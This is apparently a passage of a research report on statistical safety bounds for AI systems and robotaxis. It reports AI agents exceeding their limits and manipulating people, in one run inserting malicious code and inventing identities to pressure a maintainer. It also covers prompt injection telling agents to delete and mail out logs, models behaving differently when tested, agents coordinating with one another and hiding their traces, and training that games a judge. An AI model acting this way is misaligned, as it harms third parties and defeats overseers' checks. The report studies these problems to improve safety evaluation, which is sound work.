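The experiments covered 40 settings, combining four prompts, five temperatures, and a choice among either the model's 10 or its 20 most likely tokens at each step. Each setting had a budget of 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling found no harmful response in any of them. The search found a positive lower bound in 38, ranging from about 10⁻³⁴ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. In one experiment, it found a rarely sampled token after which the model gave the harmful answer. A developer could use such a discovery to retrain the model.

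The comparison makes sampling look worse than it is. For one of the models, the reported upper limit of 26.4% corresponds to only 12 responses, and a sample that small would miss even a 5% risk more than half the time. For risks near one in a million, though, sampling would need millions of responses, so the search has a real advantage there.

The harm classifier is a weaker point. In at least three of the four experiments, a response counts as harmful if it contains any of three terms. One response listed as harmful warns that hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi is illegal, then names Scapy, an ordinary network-analysis package. If a reader would call some of the flagged responses harmless, the lower bound on real harm is too high.

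### What a lower bound can refute

A lower bound above ε refutes the claim that the risk is at most ε. The highest lower bound here, 1.3 × 10⁻⁶, refutes a claim of at most one in a million but is compatible with a claim of at most one in 100,000. Nazeri and colleagues conclude from their harmful samples that the model cannot be certified as safe, but this holds only if the tolerated risk is below the lower bound. Such small risks can still matter for a common request, since a risk equal to the highest bound gives about a 74% chance of at least one harmful response in a million responses.

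A lower bound can't establish safety, because the true risk may be anywhere above it. A tiny lower bound can mean that the model is safe or that the search missed failures. For one prompt at temperature 1.0, the search gave a lower bound of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ and sampling gave an upper bound of 5.2%, more than 100,000 times as high.

The same tree could supply an upper bound if the search added up the probabilities of complete harmless responses instead. If a single short refusal has a probability of 97%, the risk is at most 3%, again with certainty. Certifying a risk of at most 0.1% this way would require finding harmless responses with a total probability of at least 99.9%, which is realistic only if the model nearly always gives one of a few short answers.

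### Training that ends in a safety test

Reinforcement learning from human feedback fits a reward model to people's choices between pairs of responses, then trains the language model to earn high rewards. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a cost model fitted to judgements about which of two responses is more harmful. They hold back some prompts, train on the rest, and compute an upper bound on the trained model's average cost over the held-back prompts. The procedure returns the model only if this bound is at most a chosen limit, normally zero. They impose a stricter limit during training to make the model more likely to pass.

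If the bound is valid, this is an acceptable learning procedure as Thomas and colleagues define it. The bound uses Student's t-distribution, which is only approximate here. The approximation error is small with thousands of prompts, unless rare responses have extreme costs.

A bigger problem is that the cost limit has no clear meaning. The cost model learns only from differences between two responses to the same prompt, so adding 10 to every cost would fit the judgements equally well. The fit therefore doesn't set zero as the border between harmless and harmful. An earlier method, Safe RLHF, had extra terms that pushed the costs of harmful responses up and those of harmless ones down, but Chittepu and colleagues left these out.

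Even when zero is a meaningful threshold, a low average cost can hide rare harm. If 99% of responses have a cost of −5 and 1% have a cost of 100, the average is −3.95 and the model passes easily. In Chittepu and colleagues' comparisons, 1% to 3% of the trained models' responses had costs above zero. Counting such responses would bound how often they occur. For example, if 4,000 held-out prompts produced 40, the upper limit would be 1.3% at 95% confidence.

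Researchers trained three models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and used the smallest to check the guarantee that the procedure returns an unsafe model at most 10% of the time (δ = 10%). It returned none in 30 repetitions. If the 30 data sets had been independent draws from the population, this result would put the failure rate below 9.5% with 95% confidence, just under the promised 10%, but they were resampled from one pool. Every candidate also passed the safety test, so the experiment doesn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

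The method seems to improve the models. GPT-4 judged its responses less harmful than those of Safe RLHF for 46 of 100 prompts and more harmful for 29. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Agnostic Scalable AI Safety Ensuring Framework*, build the safety test into the system. In their language experiment, a model drafts 16 answers and a smaller classifier marks each as harmful or harmless. They use labelled examples to measure how often the classifier is wrong. The system returns an answer only if the answer's estimated probability of harm is within a chosen limit, and otherwise gives a fixed refusal.

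The labelled examples also influence the classifier's training, so the usual error estimates would be too low. To compensate, Kim and colleagues consider every output within some margin of the classifier's actual output and count the least favourable one. Their theorem holds if this margin is large enough. The margin needed depends partly on how sharply the classifier's output can change, which is hard to measure for a neural network.

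They also prove what they call the first scaling law in AI safety. The classifier can err by passing unsafe actions or by blocking safe ones. To keep both error rates below α, the expected number of labelled examples is at most

A · α^(−d),

where A is a constant and d is the number of dimensions of the input. With d = 1, the requirement grows as 1/α, just as the number of clean trials needed to test a fixed system grows as 1/ε. With d = 10, halving α multiplies it by 1,024. Wasserstein balls shrink slowly because of the same exponent, and a prompt has far more than ten dimensions. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the actual requirement may be much lower.

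In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the rate of harmful answers stayed below every limit they set. At equal performance, their method was up to three times safer than earlier methods for language and up to 140 times safer for a simulated robot. But the labels in the language experiment came from a pretrained cost model, so the safety measured there is agreement with that model.

### Agent logs as true-or-false facts

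An agent that calls tools can do harm that a chatbot cannot, such as deleting a database. Baheri and Wei bound the risk of such harm in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability*. An agent's transcript can grow without limit, so they reduce it to a few true-or-false facts that an engineer selects, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether an irreversible call has gone through. The combination of these facts is the state, and the type of tool call is the action. One action, HALT, is always available and hands control to a human.

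The shield, a filter on the agent's tool calls, lists the permitted actions in each state. The engineer lists the possible next states for each state and action. The logs give the frequency of each next state, and L1 balls around these frequencies account for sampling error. Robust value iteration, a backward recursion for the worst case, then bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T calls. The bound holds for every controller whose calls pass through the filter, even one that chooses actions using the entire transcript.

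Frequencies estimated from logged runs can be biased when the outcomes affect the number of observations. Suppose the logging agent tries a tool until it works once and then stops using it, so the last recorded attempt is always a success. If the tool works half the time, the share of successes in each log averages 69%.

Baheri and Wei avoid this by fixing a sample budget for each state-action pair before they look at the logs. They use the earliest observations up to that number and discard the rest, so a version of Hoeffding's inequality for dependent sequences applies. If a pair falls short of its budget, its confidence set includes every distribution over the listed next states. The method is not valid if an engineer with old logs chooses the budget after seeing the counts. Baheri and Wei recommend a confidence sequence or held-out data in that case.

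One experiment used a 7 × 7 grid with known transition probabilities, runs of 16 steps and a tolerated risk of 10%. A filter built from 12,000 episodes had a certified risk of 7.2% and a true worst-case risk of 0.9%. The certificate was also true for all 100 new data sets drawn at each of two sizes. A hundred successes limit the share of false certificates to 3% with 95% confidence, which supports the promised limit of 5%. Discarding data made the filter more restrictive. It forbade 50.5% of state-action pairs, compared with 25.5% if the method could have used every observation.

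### When the history matters

The recursion assumes that the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. If the rest of the transcript can change these probabilities by up to η in L1 distance, increasing the radius of every ball by η restores the guarantee. Over T calls, this raises the bound by at most Tη/2.

That allowance is small in practice. The grid certificate is 2.8 percentage points below the tolerated risk, so over 16 steps the formula allows an η of only 0.0035. Baheri and Wei checked the logs for dependence on the previous state and found none, but noise alone can produce differences of about 0.17 in that check, so it would not have detected a dependence of 0.0035. The check can detect larger defects. When they removed the fact recording whether the agent had confirmation, 4 of the 7 pairs with enough data failed it. They note that passing the check does not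 prove the assumption.

### A hazard missing from the logs

The second environment imitates a file system with five tools, plus HALT. The agent must obtain confirmation and then change a file in a protected directory. It can cause harm by giving itself access before confirmation and then writing or deleting, or by deleting files elsewhere and then sending a message. The 4,000 logged episodes come from a careful agent that did neither, so none of them includes harm.

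Baheri and Wei first built a filter that treats the observed frequencies as exact. It certified zero risk and blocked nothing, and an adversarial controller then caused harm in all 200 repetitions. Their own filter treats actions that the careful agent never took as maximally uncertain, so it blocks those that could lead to harm. It blocked only 4 of the 96 state-action pairs and left the careful agent's 99% success rate unchanged. A simpler rule that blocks every pair with fewer than ten observations was also safe, but it blocked 80% of the pairs.

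The certified risk for their filter was also zero to two decimal places, which frequencies alone can't explain. With 4,000 observations, the worst case in an L1 ball gives at least 2% probability to an unsafe next state if the engineer listed one. The permitted actions therefore almost certainly have no route to harm on the engineer's lists, so the certificate depends on those lists being complete. Baheri and Wei say that adding an impossible outcome to a list is always safe, but leaving out a possible one breaks the guarantee.

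### What 1,050 clean episodes show

They then ran seven controllers behind this filter for 150 episodes each. One was the careful scripted agent, and the other six were Qwen2.5 language models of three sizes, each at two temperatures. In 39 of the 150 episodes, the first file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out. If a model proposed a forbidden call, the filter blocked it and prompted the model again. The episode ended after four blocked calls in a row.

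| Controller (language models at temperature 0) | Unsafe, no filter | Unsafe, filter | Task done, no filter | Task done, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |

None of the seven models caused harm in any of the 1,050 episodes. The 3-billion-parameter model completed more tasks with the filter, because after a refusal it went back and got the confirmation it had skipped. The smallest model completed none, because it always started with a forbidden call.

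Without the certificate, 150 clean episodes for one controller give an upper limit of 2.0% on its risk at 95% confidence. To claim a limit for all seven controllers at once, an evaluator has to divide δ by seven, which raises the limit to 3.2%. Pooling all 1,050 episodes gives 0.28%, but this limits only the average of the seven risks. If one controller had a risk of nearly 2% and the other six had none, there would still be a 5% chance that all 1,050 episodes would be clean. The pooled limit applies to a single controller only if all seven have the same risk.

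Pooling also requires independent episodes. Baheri and Wei give one count of attacked episodes, 39 of 150, which suggests that all seven controllers faced the same 150 situations. If so, there were only 150 independent draws. A rare situation in which all seven fail could then have a probability of up to 2.0%, so the upper limit on their average failure rate would also be 2.0%.

The mix of situations also matters. For any one controller, 39 attacked episodes without a failure limit its risk under attack to 7.4%. Unlike the count, the certificate covers an agent under constant attack, but the count requires no assumption about the facts or the lists.

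### Ten runs in 122

The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report*, released in August 2026, describes 122 runs of a cyber-security challenge with seven models, in which much more capable agents had an open internet connection. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to press a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

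If the runs were independent, 10 in 122 would give an upper limit of 13.5% and a lower limit of 4.5%, each at 95% confidence. The pooled figure does not show that nearly all the unsanctioned actions came from one model, Anthropic's Mythos 5.

| Runs | With unsanctioned action | 95% upper limit, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 13.5% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 13% |
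| The other five | 0 of 44 | 6.6% |

The pooled limit of 13.5% is below the 21% observed for Mythos 5, so it is unsuitable as a limit for that model.

The runs were not independent, however. AISI found that one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and that later agents found and used these. One unsanctioned action could therefore make others more likely. Correcting the limits in the table for this would require knowing how strong the effect was, so they are only a rough guide. The conclusion that such behaviour is possible doesn't require the runs to be independent.

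Even with independent runs, the limits would cover only the conditions of this evaluation. AISI had enabled internet access, disabled the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and not told the agents to avoid social engineering. Some prompts were also misconfigured, which led the agent to conclude wrongly that it had to go beyond the task's scope to solve it. None of the models is publicly available in that configuration.

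The evaluation also drew attention because a security alarm went off. A batch of runs noticed because of an incident will tend to have a higher rate than a typical batch, so the lower limit of 4.5% does not apply to AISI's evaluations in general. AISI is now auditing earlier evaluations for similar behaviour.

The upper limit again depends heavily on which event counts as unsafe. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so if only such harm counts, the record is 0 of 122 and the upper limit is 2.4%. That limit reflects the maintainer's caution as well as the agents' behavior.

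### When the judge is wrong

All these counts assume that the judge labels every output correctly. Suppose the judge catches a share s of harmful outputs and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones. The probability that it flags an output is then

sp + f(1 − p).

If a judge flags a fraction s of harmful outputs and the risk of a harmful output is p, the probability that it flags an output is at least sp. If u is an upper bound on this flagging probability, then p is at most u/s. A judge that misses one harmful output in ten has s = 0.9, which raises the bound for 1,000 clean trials from 0.30% to 0.33%. False alarms loosen the bound but cannot invalidate it.

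False flags can invalidate a lower bound on the rate of harm, but missed harm cannot, which is the reverse of the situation for upper bounds. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, a perfectly safe model will receive about ten flags in 1,000 trials. An evaluator who ignores this could reject a true claim of safety.

The evaluator also has to estimate s, the share of harmful outputs that the judge catches. Suppose people confirm that 100 outputs are harmful and the judge catches 90 of them. If the evaluator assigns half of δ to this estimate, s could be as low as 82%. If the other half goes to the 1,000 clean trials, the bound on the risk becomes 0.45% instead of 0.33%.

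This correction works only if the judge is equally good at catching the tested model's harmful outputs, and training can make that false. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are harmful and the judge catches 90% of those. A developer then trains the model until the judge flags nothing. If training removes exactly the harmful outputs that the judge can catch, 0.1% of outputs are still harmful and the judge catches none of them. After 100,000 clean trials, dividing by 0.9 would give a bound of 0.0033%, about a thirtieth of the true rate.

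The two training methods above can have this problem. Chittepu and colleagues use the same cost model for training and for the safety test, and Kim and colleagues train and test their classifier on labels from a cost model. Testing on held-out prompts doesn't help, because the judge makes the same mistakes on new prompts. People, or at least a judge that played no part in training, would have to label a fresh sample of outputs. If people label 1,000 random outputs and find no harm, the bound on the rate of harmful outputs is 0.30%, with no assumption about the automatic judge.

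### When the model recognises the test

Every bound from test trials assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. A language model can break this assumption in a way that a cart cannot, by behaving differently when the prompt, the tools or the simulated users' behaviour reveals that it is being tested.

Suppose a model recognises a share r of tests as tests and is always safe in those, but has the same risk in the rest as in use. Its risk across all tests is then 1 − r times its risk in use, so the evaluator has to divide the bound by 1 − r. With 1,000 clean trials, the bound of 0.30% rises to 3% if the model recognises 90% of tests and to 30% if it recognises 99%. Above about 99.7%, the bound is vacuous. More clean trials lower the corrected bound as long as r is below 1, but the evaluator can't work out r from a clean record.

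An agent may also treat real people worse than it would in ordinary use if it mistakes them for characters in an exercise. AISI could not establish when its agents took a situation to be real and when they took it to be a fictional test, and it describes the evidence so far as mixed. The rate of 10 in 122 runs could therefore overstate or understate how often the same agents would behave this way in ordinary use, even with the same tools and settings.

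Baheri and Wei's filter largely avoids this problem. Its bound holds for every controller restricted to permitted actions, including a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use. Only the environment has to respond in use as it did in the logs. The difficulty is instead in listing the actions and outcomes, which is much harder for an open internet connection than for five file tools. AISI allowed internet access so that its agents could download software, but the agents used it to contact strangers. If an engineer had listed "use the internet" as a single action, the filter would have had to block the downloads to prevent the messages.

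## Records from systems in use, and bounds that add prior belief

Operating records come from the situations a system encountered in use, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume a shift radius for the period they cover. They can also be far larger than any test. But the evaluator doesn't control the conditions, the software version or what gets recorded. Self-driving cars are a good example of both the advantages and the drawback, because American operators must report their crashes to the federal government.

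### From 275 million test miles to 271 million in service

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Each mile is a trial, and the unsafe event is a death. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A clean record of n miles gives a 95% upper limit of about ln(20)/n, so matching the human rate takes

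n = ln(20)/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. Kalra and Paddock concluded that the fleets of the time would need tens and sometimes hundreds of years for such demonstrations, and that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence.

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). It adds about 50 million miles a quarter, so it now covers RAND's 275 million miles in about 16 months. But that distance is enough only if nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to 435 million miles, and two raise it to 578 million. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to compare fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, so its published comparisons use more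 frequent events.

Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. These rates imply about 182 injury crashes, compared with 1,023 expected at the human rate. An exact 95% interval for Waymo's rate runs from 0.58 to 0.78, which puts the reduction between 79% and 85% if the human benchmark is right. For crashes with serious or fatal injuries, the reported reduction is 95%, or 55 fewer crashes. That implies about three crashes where 58 were expected, and a 95% interval for the reduction of 85% to 99%.

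The results for single cities are much less certain. Waymo's safety page, with data through March 2026, lists a 100% reduction in serious-injury crashes for three cities.

| City | Miles (millions) | Serious-injury crashes | 95% upper limit per million miles | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 51.8 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 15.8 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 5.4 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.23 |

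Only the Los Angeles record rules out the human rate. In Atlanta, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have had no such crash 29% of the time.

### How good is the benchmark?

The intervals above allow for chance in Waymo's crash count but not for errors in the human rate. Waymo builds its human benchmark from police reports, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people never report to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo does not adjust the benchmark for time of day, although it acknowledges that crash rates are usually higher late at night.

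The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, independently compared Waymo's robotaxis with human drivers, using about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 64 crashes, so its 95% interval is roughly 0.99 to 1.63. The IIHS also found 81% fewer injury crashes, but in Austin the robotaxis' overall crash rate was 4% higher than human drivers'. Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* correctly concludes that the study supports Waymo's current figures but doesn't verify them, because it covers fewer and older miles.

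Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) collects several criticisms. David Harkey, the president of the IIHS, thinks current data collection is too weak to continuously monitor a large expansion. Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, says that aggregate dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual failures and minor incidents. Other critics object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the reduction may largely reflect automatic emergency braking. Because this last objection concerns the cause of the reduction rather than its size, it matters to a regulator who could require better brakes on ordinary cars, but much less to one who wants to know whether robotaxis injure fewer people than today's traffic does.

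### One record, several distributions

A binomial or Poisson bound for a fleet assumes that every mile carries the same risk, but a software update can change that risk in every car at once. Suppose a company replaces its driving software every quarter and drives 50 million miles with each version. A quarter without a death bounds the current version's death rate at 6 per 100 million miles, which is 5.5 times the human rate. No version would reach the 275 million deathless miles needed to bound its rate at the human level, however large the company's total became. Pooling the versions would bound only their average risk, as with the seven controllers behind the agent filter.

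One could instead extrapolate a trend. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted eight models of software improvement to 51 months of Waymo's test data, including 528 disengagements, when a human driver took over. Many of the raw forecasts were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic, and recalibrating them against their own past errors removed most of the bias. But Zhao and colleagues reject such models for deciding whether a system meets a very strict safety requirement, because that decision depends on the forecast after the latest change. If the change made the system worse, the forecast would not reflect it until the next failure.

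In a new city, the same software faces different situations. Waymo's reduction in injury crashes was 90% in San Francisco but 62% in Los Angeles, partly because the human rates differ so much (7.25 and 2.42 per million miles). The reduction also varies by type of crash. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% below the benchmark, while front-to-rear crashes were only 48% below it. A city with few intersections and much stop-and-go traffic could therefore see a smaller benefit from identical software. Waymo plans to start in Toronto in 2028, but according to its page, its present cities get no significant snow, so no number of miles in Phoenix can show how the system performs in it.

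A change in reporting rules can alter the crash count while the driving stays the same. The federal order counts any physical contact as a crash, and Infobae reports 797 for Waymo in six months. Waymo analysed the severity of reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and in 41% of them every vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. If regulators stopped requiring reports of such contacts, the count for the analysed group would fall by 41% with no gain in safety. An evaluator has to apply one definition to the entire record, or start a new record when the definition changes.

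### Events that nobody noticed

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed breaches during evaluations dating back to April, and in August OpenAI learned of unauthorised access in June. A count of incidents made in the meantime would have omitted them.

Let s be the detection rate, the probability that an unsafe event is recorded. The bound rises from u to u/s, as it did for a judge that misses some harmful text. If events can be discovered late, s depends on the age of each trial. Suppose an operator runs 100 trials a month for ten months, and each undiscovered event has a 20% chance of being discovered each following month. The detection rate is 20% for trials one month old and 89% for those ten months old, and averages 64%. If no event has been discovered after the 1,000 trials, the 95% bound is 0.47% instead of the 0.30% it would be if every event were recorded. Ten more months without a discovery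 would lower it to 0.31%, even if the operator ran no further trials.

If the detection rate s is unknown, a clean record gives no useful bound on the risk p. The probability of a clean record is (1 − sp)ⁿ, which depends only on the product sp. A risk of 0.3% with perfect detection and a risk of 30% with a detection rate of 1% produce clean records equally often, so the two can't be distinguished from the records. If s could be zero, even a risk of 100% fits the data, and the only valid bound is 1. More trials narrow the range for sp, but they don't lower this bound.

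An operator can't estimate s from detected events alone, because the missed events aren't in the record. Planting known events works better. If a monitor catches all 50 simulated breaches planted by a test team, and the evaluator assigns half of δ to this test, s is at least 93%. Combined with 1,000 clean trials, that gives a bound of 0.40%. The calculation assumes that real breaches are as easy to detect as planted ones, which would be false for an agent that hides its traces.

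Cars have an advantage here because their sensors register contact, but injuries are harder to establish. Waymo uses police reports to decide whether an injury was serious, and it marks a case as unknown if the report does not arrive before publication. Only about three serious crashes are on record, so one more would move the lower end of the interval for the reduction from 85% to 82%.

### A partial prior and its worst case

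When trials are scarce, some evaluators add what they believed before the trials began. A full Bayesian analysis needs a prior probability for every possible level of risk. When a record contains few failures or none, the answer depends heavily on details of the prior that nobody can justify. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the part of the prior that the evaluator can defend, then takes the worst case over every prior consistent with that part. Bishop, Littlewood, Strigini and others developed the method for conventional safety software, such as the software in nuclear protection systems.

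Suppose an evaluator believes with probability θ that a system has no fault, in which case p = 0. She has no opinion about how the remaining probability, 1 − θ, is spread over other risks. If all of it were on one risk p, Bayes' rule would give the following probability of failure at the next trial after n clean ones:

(1 − θ)p(1 − p)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ).

Let r be the highest value of this fraction for any p. Spreading the remaining belief over several risks cannot give more than r, because the numerator is at most r times the denominator for each p, and averaging both over p preserves that inequality. The worst prior therefore puts all the remaining belief on a single risk. For θ = 0.9 and n = 1,000, that risk is about 0.104%, and r is about 0.000039.

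The numerator contains p(1 − p)ⁿ, the failure probability of the strict gate, which peaks at 0.37/n. When θ is close to 1, r is therefore roughly

0.37(1 − θ)/(θn),

so halving the doubt about halves the result. Ten times as many clean trials have about the same effect as raising θ from 0.9 to 0.99.

The assumption of a possibly faultless system suits simple protection software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects it for self-driving cars, which rely on imperfect machine learning for a complex task. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a weaker belief, that with probability θ the risk is at most an engineering target ε. They set ε at a hundredth of the human death rate. After a clean record, the worst prior puts θ exactly at ε and the rest just above the limit b that the evaluator wants to claim. The posterior probability that the risk is at most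 b then reaches 95% when

n ≥ ln(19(1 − θ)/θ)/(b − ε).

If b equals the human death rate, this gives 69 million miles for θ = 0.9 and 476 million for θ = 0.1. The table compares the two kinds of belief.

| θ | Belief in no fault: worst chance of failure at the next trial, after 1,000 clean ones | Belief in the target: deathless miles needed to claim the human rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 110 in 100,000 | 476 million |
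| 0.5 | 28 in 100,000 | 273 million |
| 0.9 | 3.9 in 100,000 | 69 million |
| 0.99 | 0.4 in 100,000 | none |

An evaluator who starts out 95% sure that the car meets the target needs no miles, because the conclusion is already assumed in the prior. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simulations, or on verifying a simple safety subsystem that can stop the car without machine learning. They admit that justifying a strong enough prior belief in the level of safety now wanted from such cars "remains an unsolved problem".

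### After the first failure

A single death raises the requirement for θ = 0.9 from 69 million miles to about 1.56 billion, while RAND's method goes only from 275 to 435 million. After a death, the prior must also include a lowest possible risk, which Zhao and colleagues set at 10⁻¹⁵ per mile to allow for events such as a catastrophic tyre failure. The worst prior assumes that a good car has exactly this risk. A death would then be almost impossible for a good car, so the one that occurred is strong evidence that the car is bad. Raising the lowest risk to 10⁻¹² would cut the requirement to about 920 million miles, although no road test could distinguish a risk of 10⁻¹² from one of 10⁻¹⁵.

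Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that even this cautious method can be too optimistic when the record lacks detail. They consider a monitor that decides whether a car should intervene and can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. Before any failure, separating the two types in the analysis makes no difference. After one failure, an assessor who knows only the total can regain 95% confidence with a finite number of further successes. If she knows the type, but her prior sets a minimum only for the total failure rate, she can never regain it. Under the worst prior, good monitors may never make that type of error, so one instance rules out every good monitor.

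Setting a separate minimum for each type makes recovery possible again, but it can be very slow. In one of Salako and Muhammad's calculations, recovery takes about 10¹³ further successes, roughly a thousand times as many as in the analysis without types. When the record omits the types, they recommend computing the confidence for every possible split of the failures among the types and using the lowest value. They don't model wrong labels or missed events, so the detection problem remains.

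They also examine what happens when the assessor doubts that the trials are independent. As failure-free trials accumulate, the worst-case confidence first rises, then falls towards zero, because a risky system can run for long stretches without failing, for instance while driving conditions stay easy. A very long failure-free run is then better explained by such a stretch than by a system that fails rarely but independently. A larger fleet operating in the same easy conditions would not remove this limit on what a failure-free record can prove.

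### The most cautious plausible theory

Both methods so far describe the system by one or two failure rates. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) seek a bound for each action an AI proposes in each situation, so that a guardrail can block dangerous actions. They start with a countable list of theories, each of which gives probabilities for everything the system might observe and for the harm an action would cause. Each theory i has a prior weight P(i), and conditioning on the observations Z gives its posterior weight P(i | Z). They assume that one theory on the list, i*, is true.

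If the observations are independent draws from one distribution, the posterior weight of the true theory tends to 1. After enough observations, the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and harm probability assigns harm a probability at least as high as the true one. But the theorem doesn't specify how many observations this takes, so it provides no guarantee for a particular sample size.

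Their main result drops the assumption of independence. If i* is true, the reciprocal of its posterior weight never increases on average as data arrive. The inequality behind confidence sequences then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior weight of the truth never falls below δP(i*). Now rank the theories by posterior weight, and keep each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. Call this set S. If α is less than δP(i*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, at all times and for all actions x,

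Pr(harm | x, i*, Z) ≤ max Pr(harm | x, i, Z), with the maximum over the theories i in S.

The proof uses the fact that the combined weight is at most 1, so a theory whose weight is at least δP(i*) meets the condition and stays in S. S is therefore a confidence set for the true theory, and the inequality is the usual worst-case bound over S.

The price depends on how much weight the prior gave to the truth. Take 1,000 equally likely theories under which a system's risk is 0%, 0.1%, 0.2% and so on up to 99.9%. With δ = 5%, α must be just below 0.00005. After 1,000 clean trials, the riskiest theory left in S has a risk of 0.9%, compared with 0.30% for the exact binomial bound. Part of the difference pays for a bound that holds at all times. To cover a truth with a prior weight of only one in a million, α has to be a thousand times smaller, and the bound rises to 1.6%. For a clean record, the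 bound is roughly

(ln(1/δ) + ln(1/P(i*)))/n.

The logarithm keeps the number of trials needed modest for small lists. But if a theory of the world takes 1,000 bits to write down, and each bit halves its prior weight, certifying a risk of 1% would take about 70,000 clean trials. If the true theory is not on the list, its weight is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

Undetected events are a problem here too. Bengio and colleagues compare a theory that predicts when harm occurs with one that predicts when harm is recorded. As long as recording works, both make the same predictions, so the data don't favour either one. A small enough α keeps both in S. If tampering with the records also counts as harm under the true theory, the guardrail can then try to prevent the first instance of tampering.

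The guardrails were tested on an artificial game with ten actions and 1,024 possible reward rules, in which a reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the episode. With α close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler guardrail that averages the harm probability over the posterior. The 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005 in this game. At much larger values, the guardrail's estimate still exceeded the true harm probability more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly for the safer actions. For actions with a 50% chance of an explosion, the estimate was usually too low.

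Bengio and colleagues list six open problems:

- limiting how often the guardrail blocks harmless actions
- estimating the posterior at a reasonable cost
- finding the cautious theory quickly enough to use it while the system runs
- working with partial theories, since a complete one would be too large
- turning a description of harm in ordinary language into an event with a probability
- correcting for errors in the neural networks that would estimate all this, including loopholes that an agent might learn to exploit

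The last of these is the most serious for a safety claim, because the theorem applies to the exact posterior. An agent that searches for actions the guardrail permits will tend to find those whose harm the approximation underestimates.

Later work in this line, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), addresses a different risk. It describes a predictor that learns to approximate the posterior and never receives a reward for the consequences of its answers. Under assumptions about training and about how rare dangerous predictors are, the paper bounds the probability that training produces one whose errors combine to cause harm. The guarantee is relative to the posterior rather than the truth, so it does not cover honest mistakes from too little data. A predictor could meet it and still approve an action whose danger appears nowhere in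 its data.

### Can a belief count as evidence?

One objection to these methods is that θ = 0.9 is an opinion. Two evaluators with the same 1,000 clean trials get results that differ by a factor of seven if one sets θ to 0.9 and the other to 0.5, and there is no way to tell from the trials which of them is right. A developer who wants approval also has a reason to choose the higher value.

Defenders can reply that ignoring relevant knowledge has drawbacks too. If engineers have verified an emergency stop, a method that uses only miles driven leaves that evidence out. A partial prior also makes the added belief explicit, whereas many of the assumptions in a full prior are hidden in the shape of a curve. That is a good argument for stating the belief, but it doesn't show that 0.9 is correct. An evaluator can reduce the problem by reporting the weakest belief that would support the claim. To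 claim that the next trial fails with a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 after 1,000 clean trials, she needs a θ of at least 77%, and others can then judge whether the engineering evidence justifies that belief.

The result of 4 in 100,000 limits the average failure rate of a group of systems, and is not a tighter version of the 0.30% confidence bound. If 90% of the systems submitted for approval really have no fault, those that complete 1,000 clean trials will fail at the next one at most 4 times in 100,000 on average. A confidence bound gives no such limit for approved systems. But the figure would be invalid as a 95% confidence bound, because a system with a risk of 0.1% completes 1,000 clean trials 37% of the time, and 4 in 100,000 is then too low by a factor of 25.

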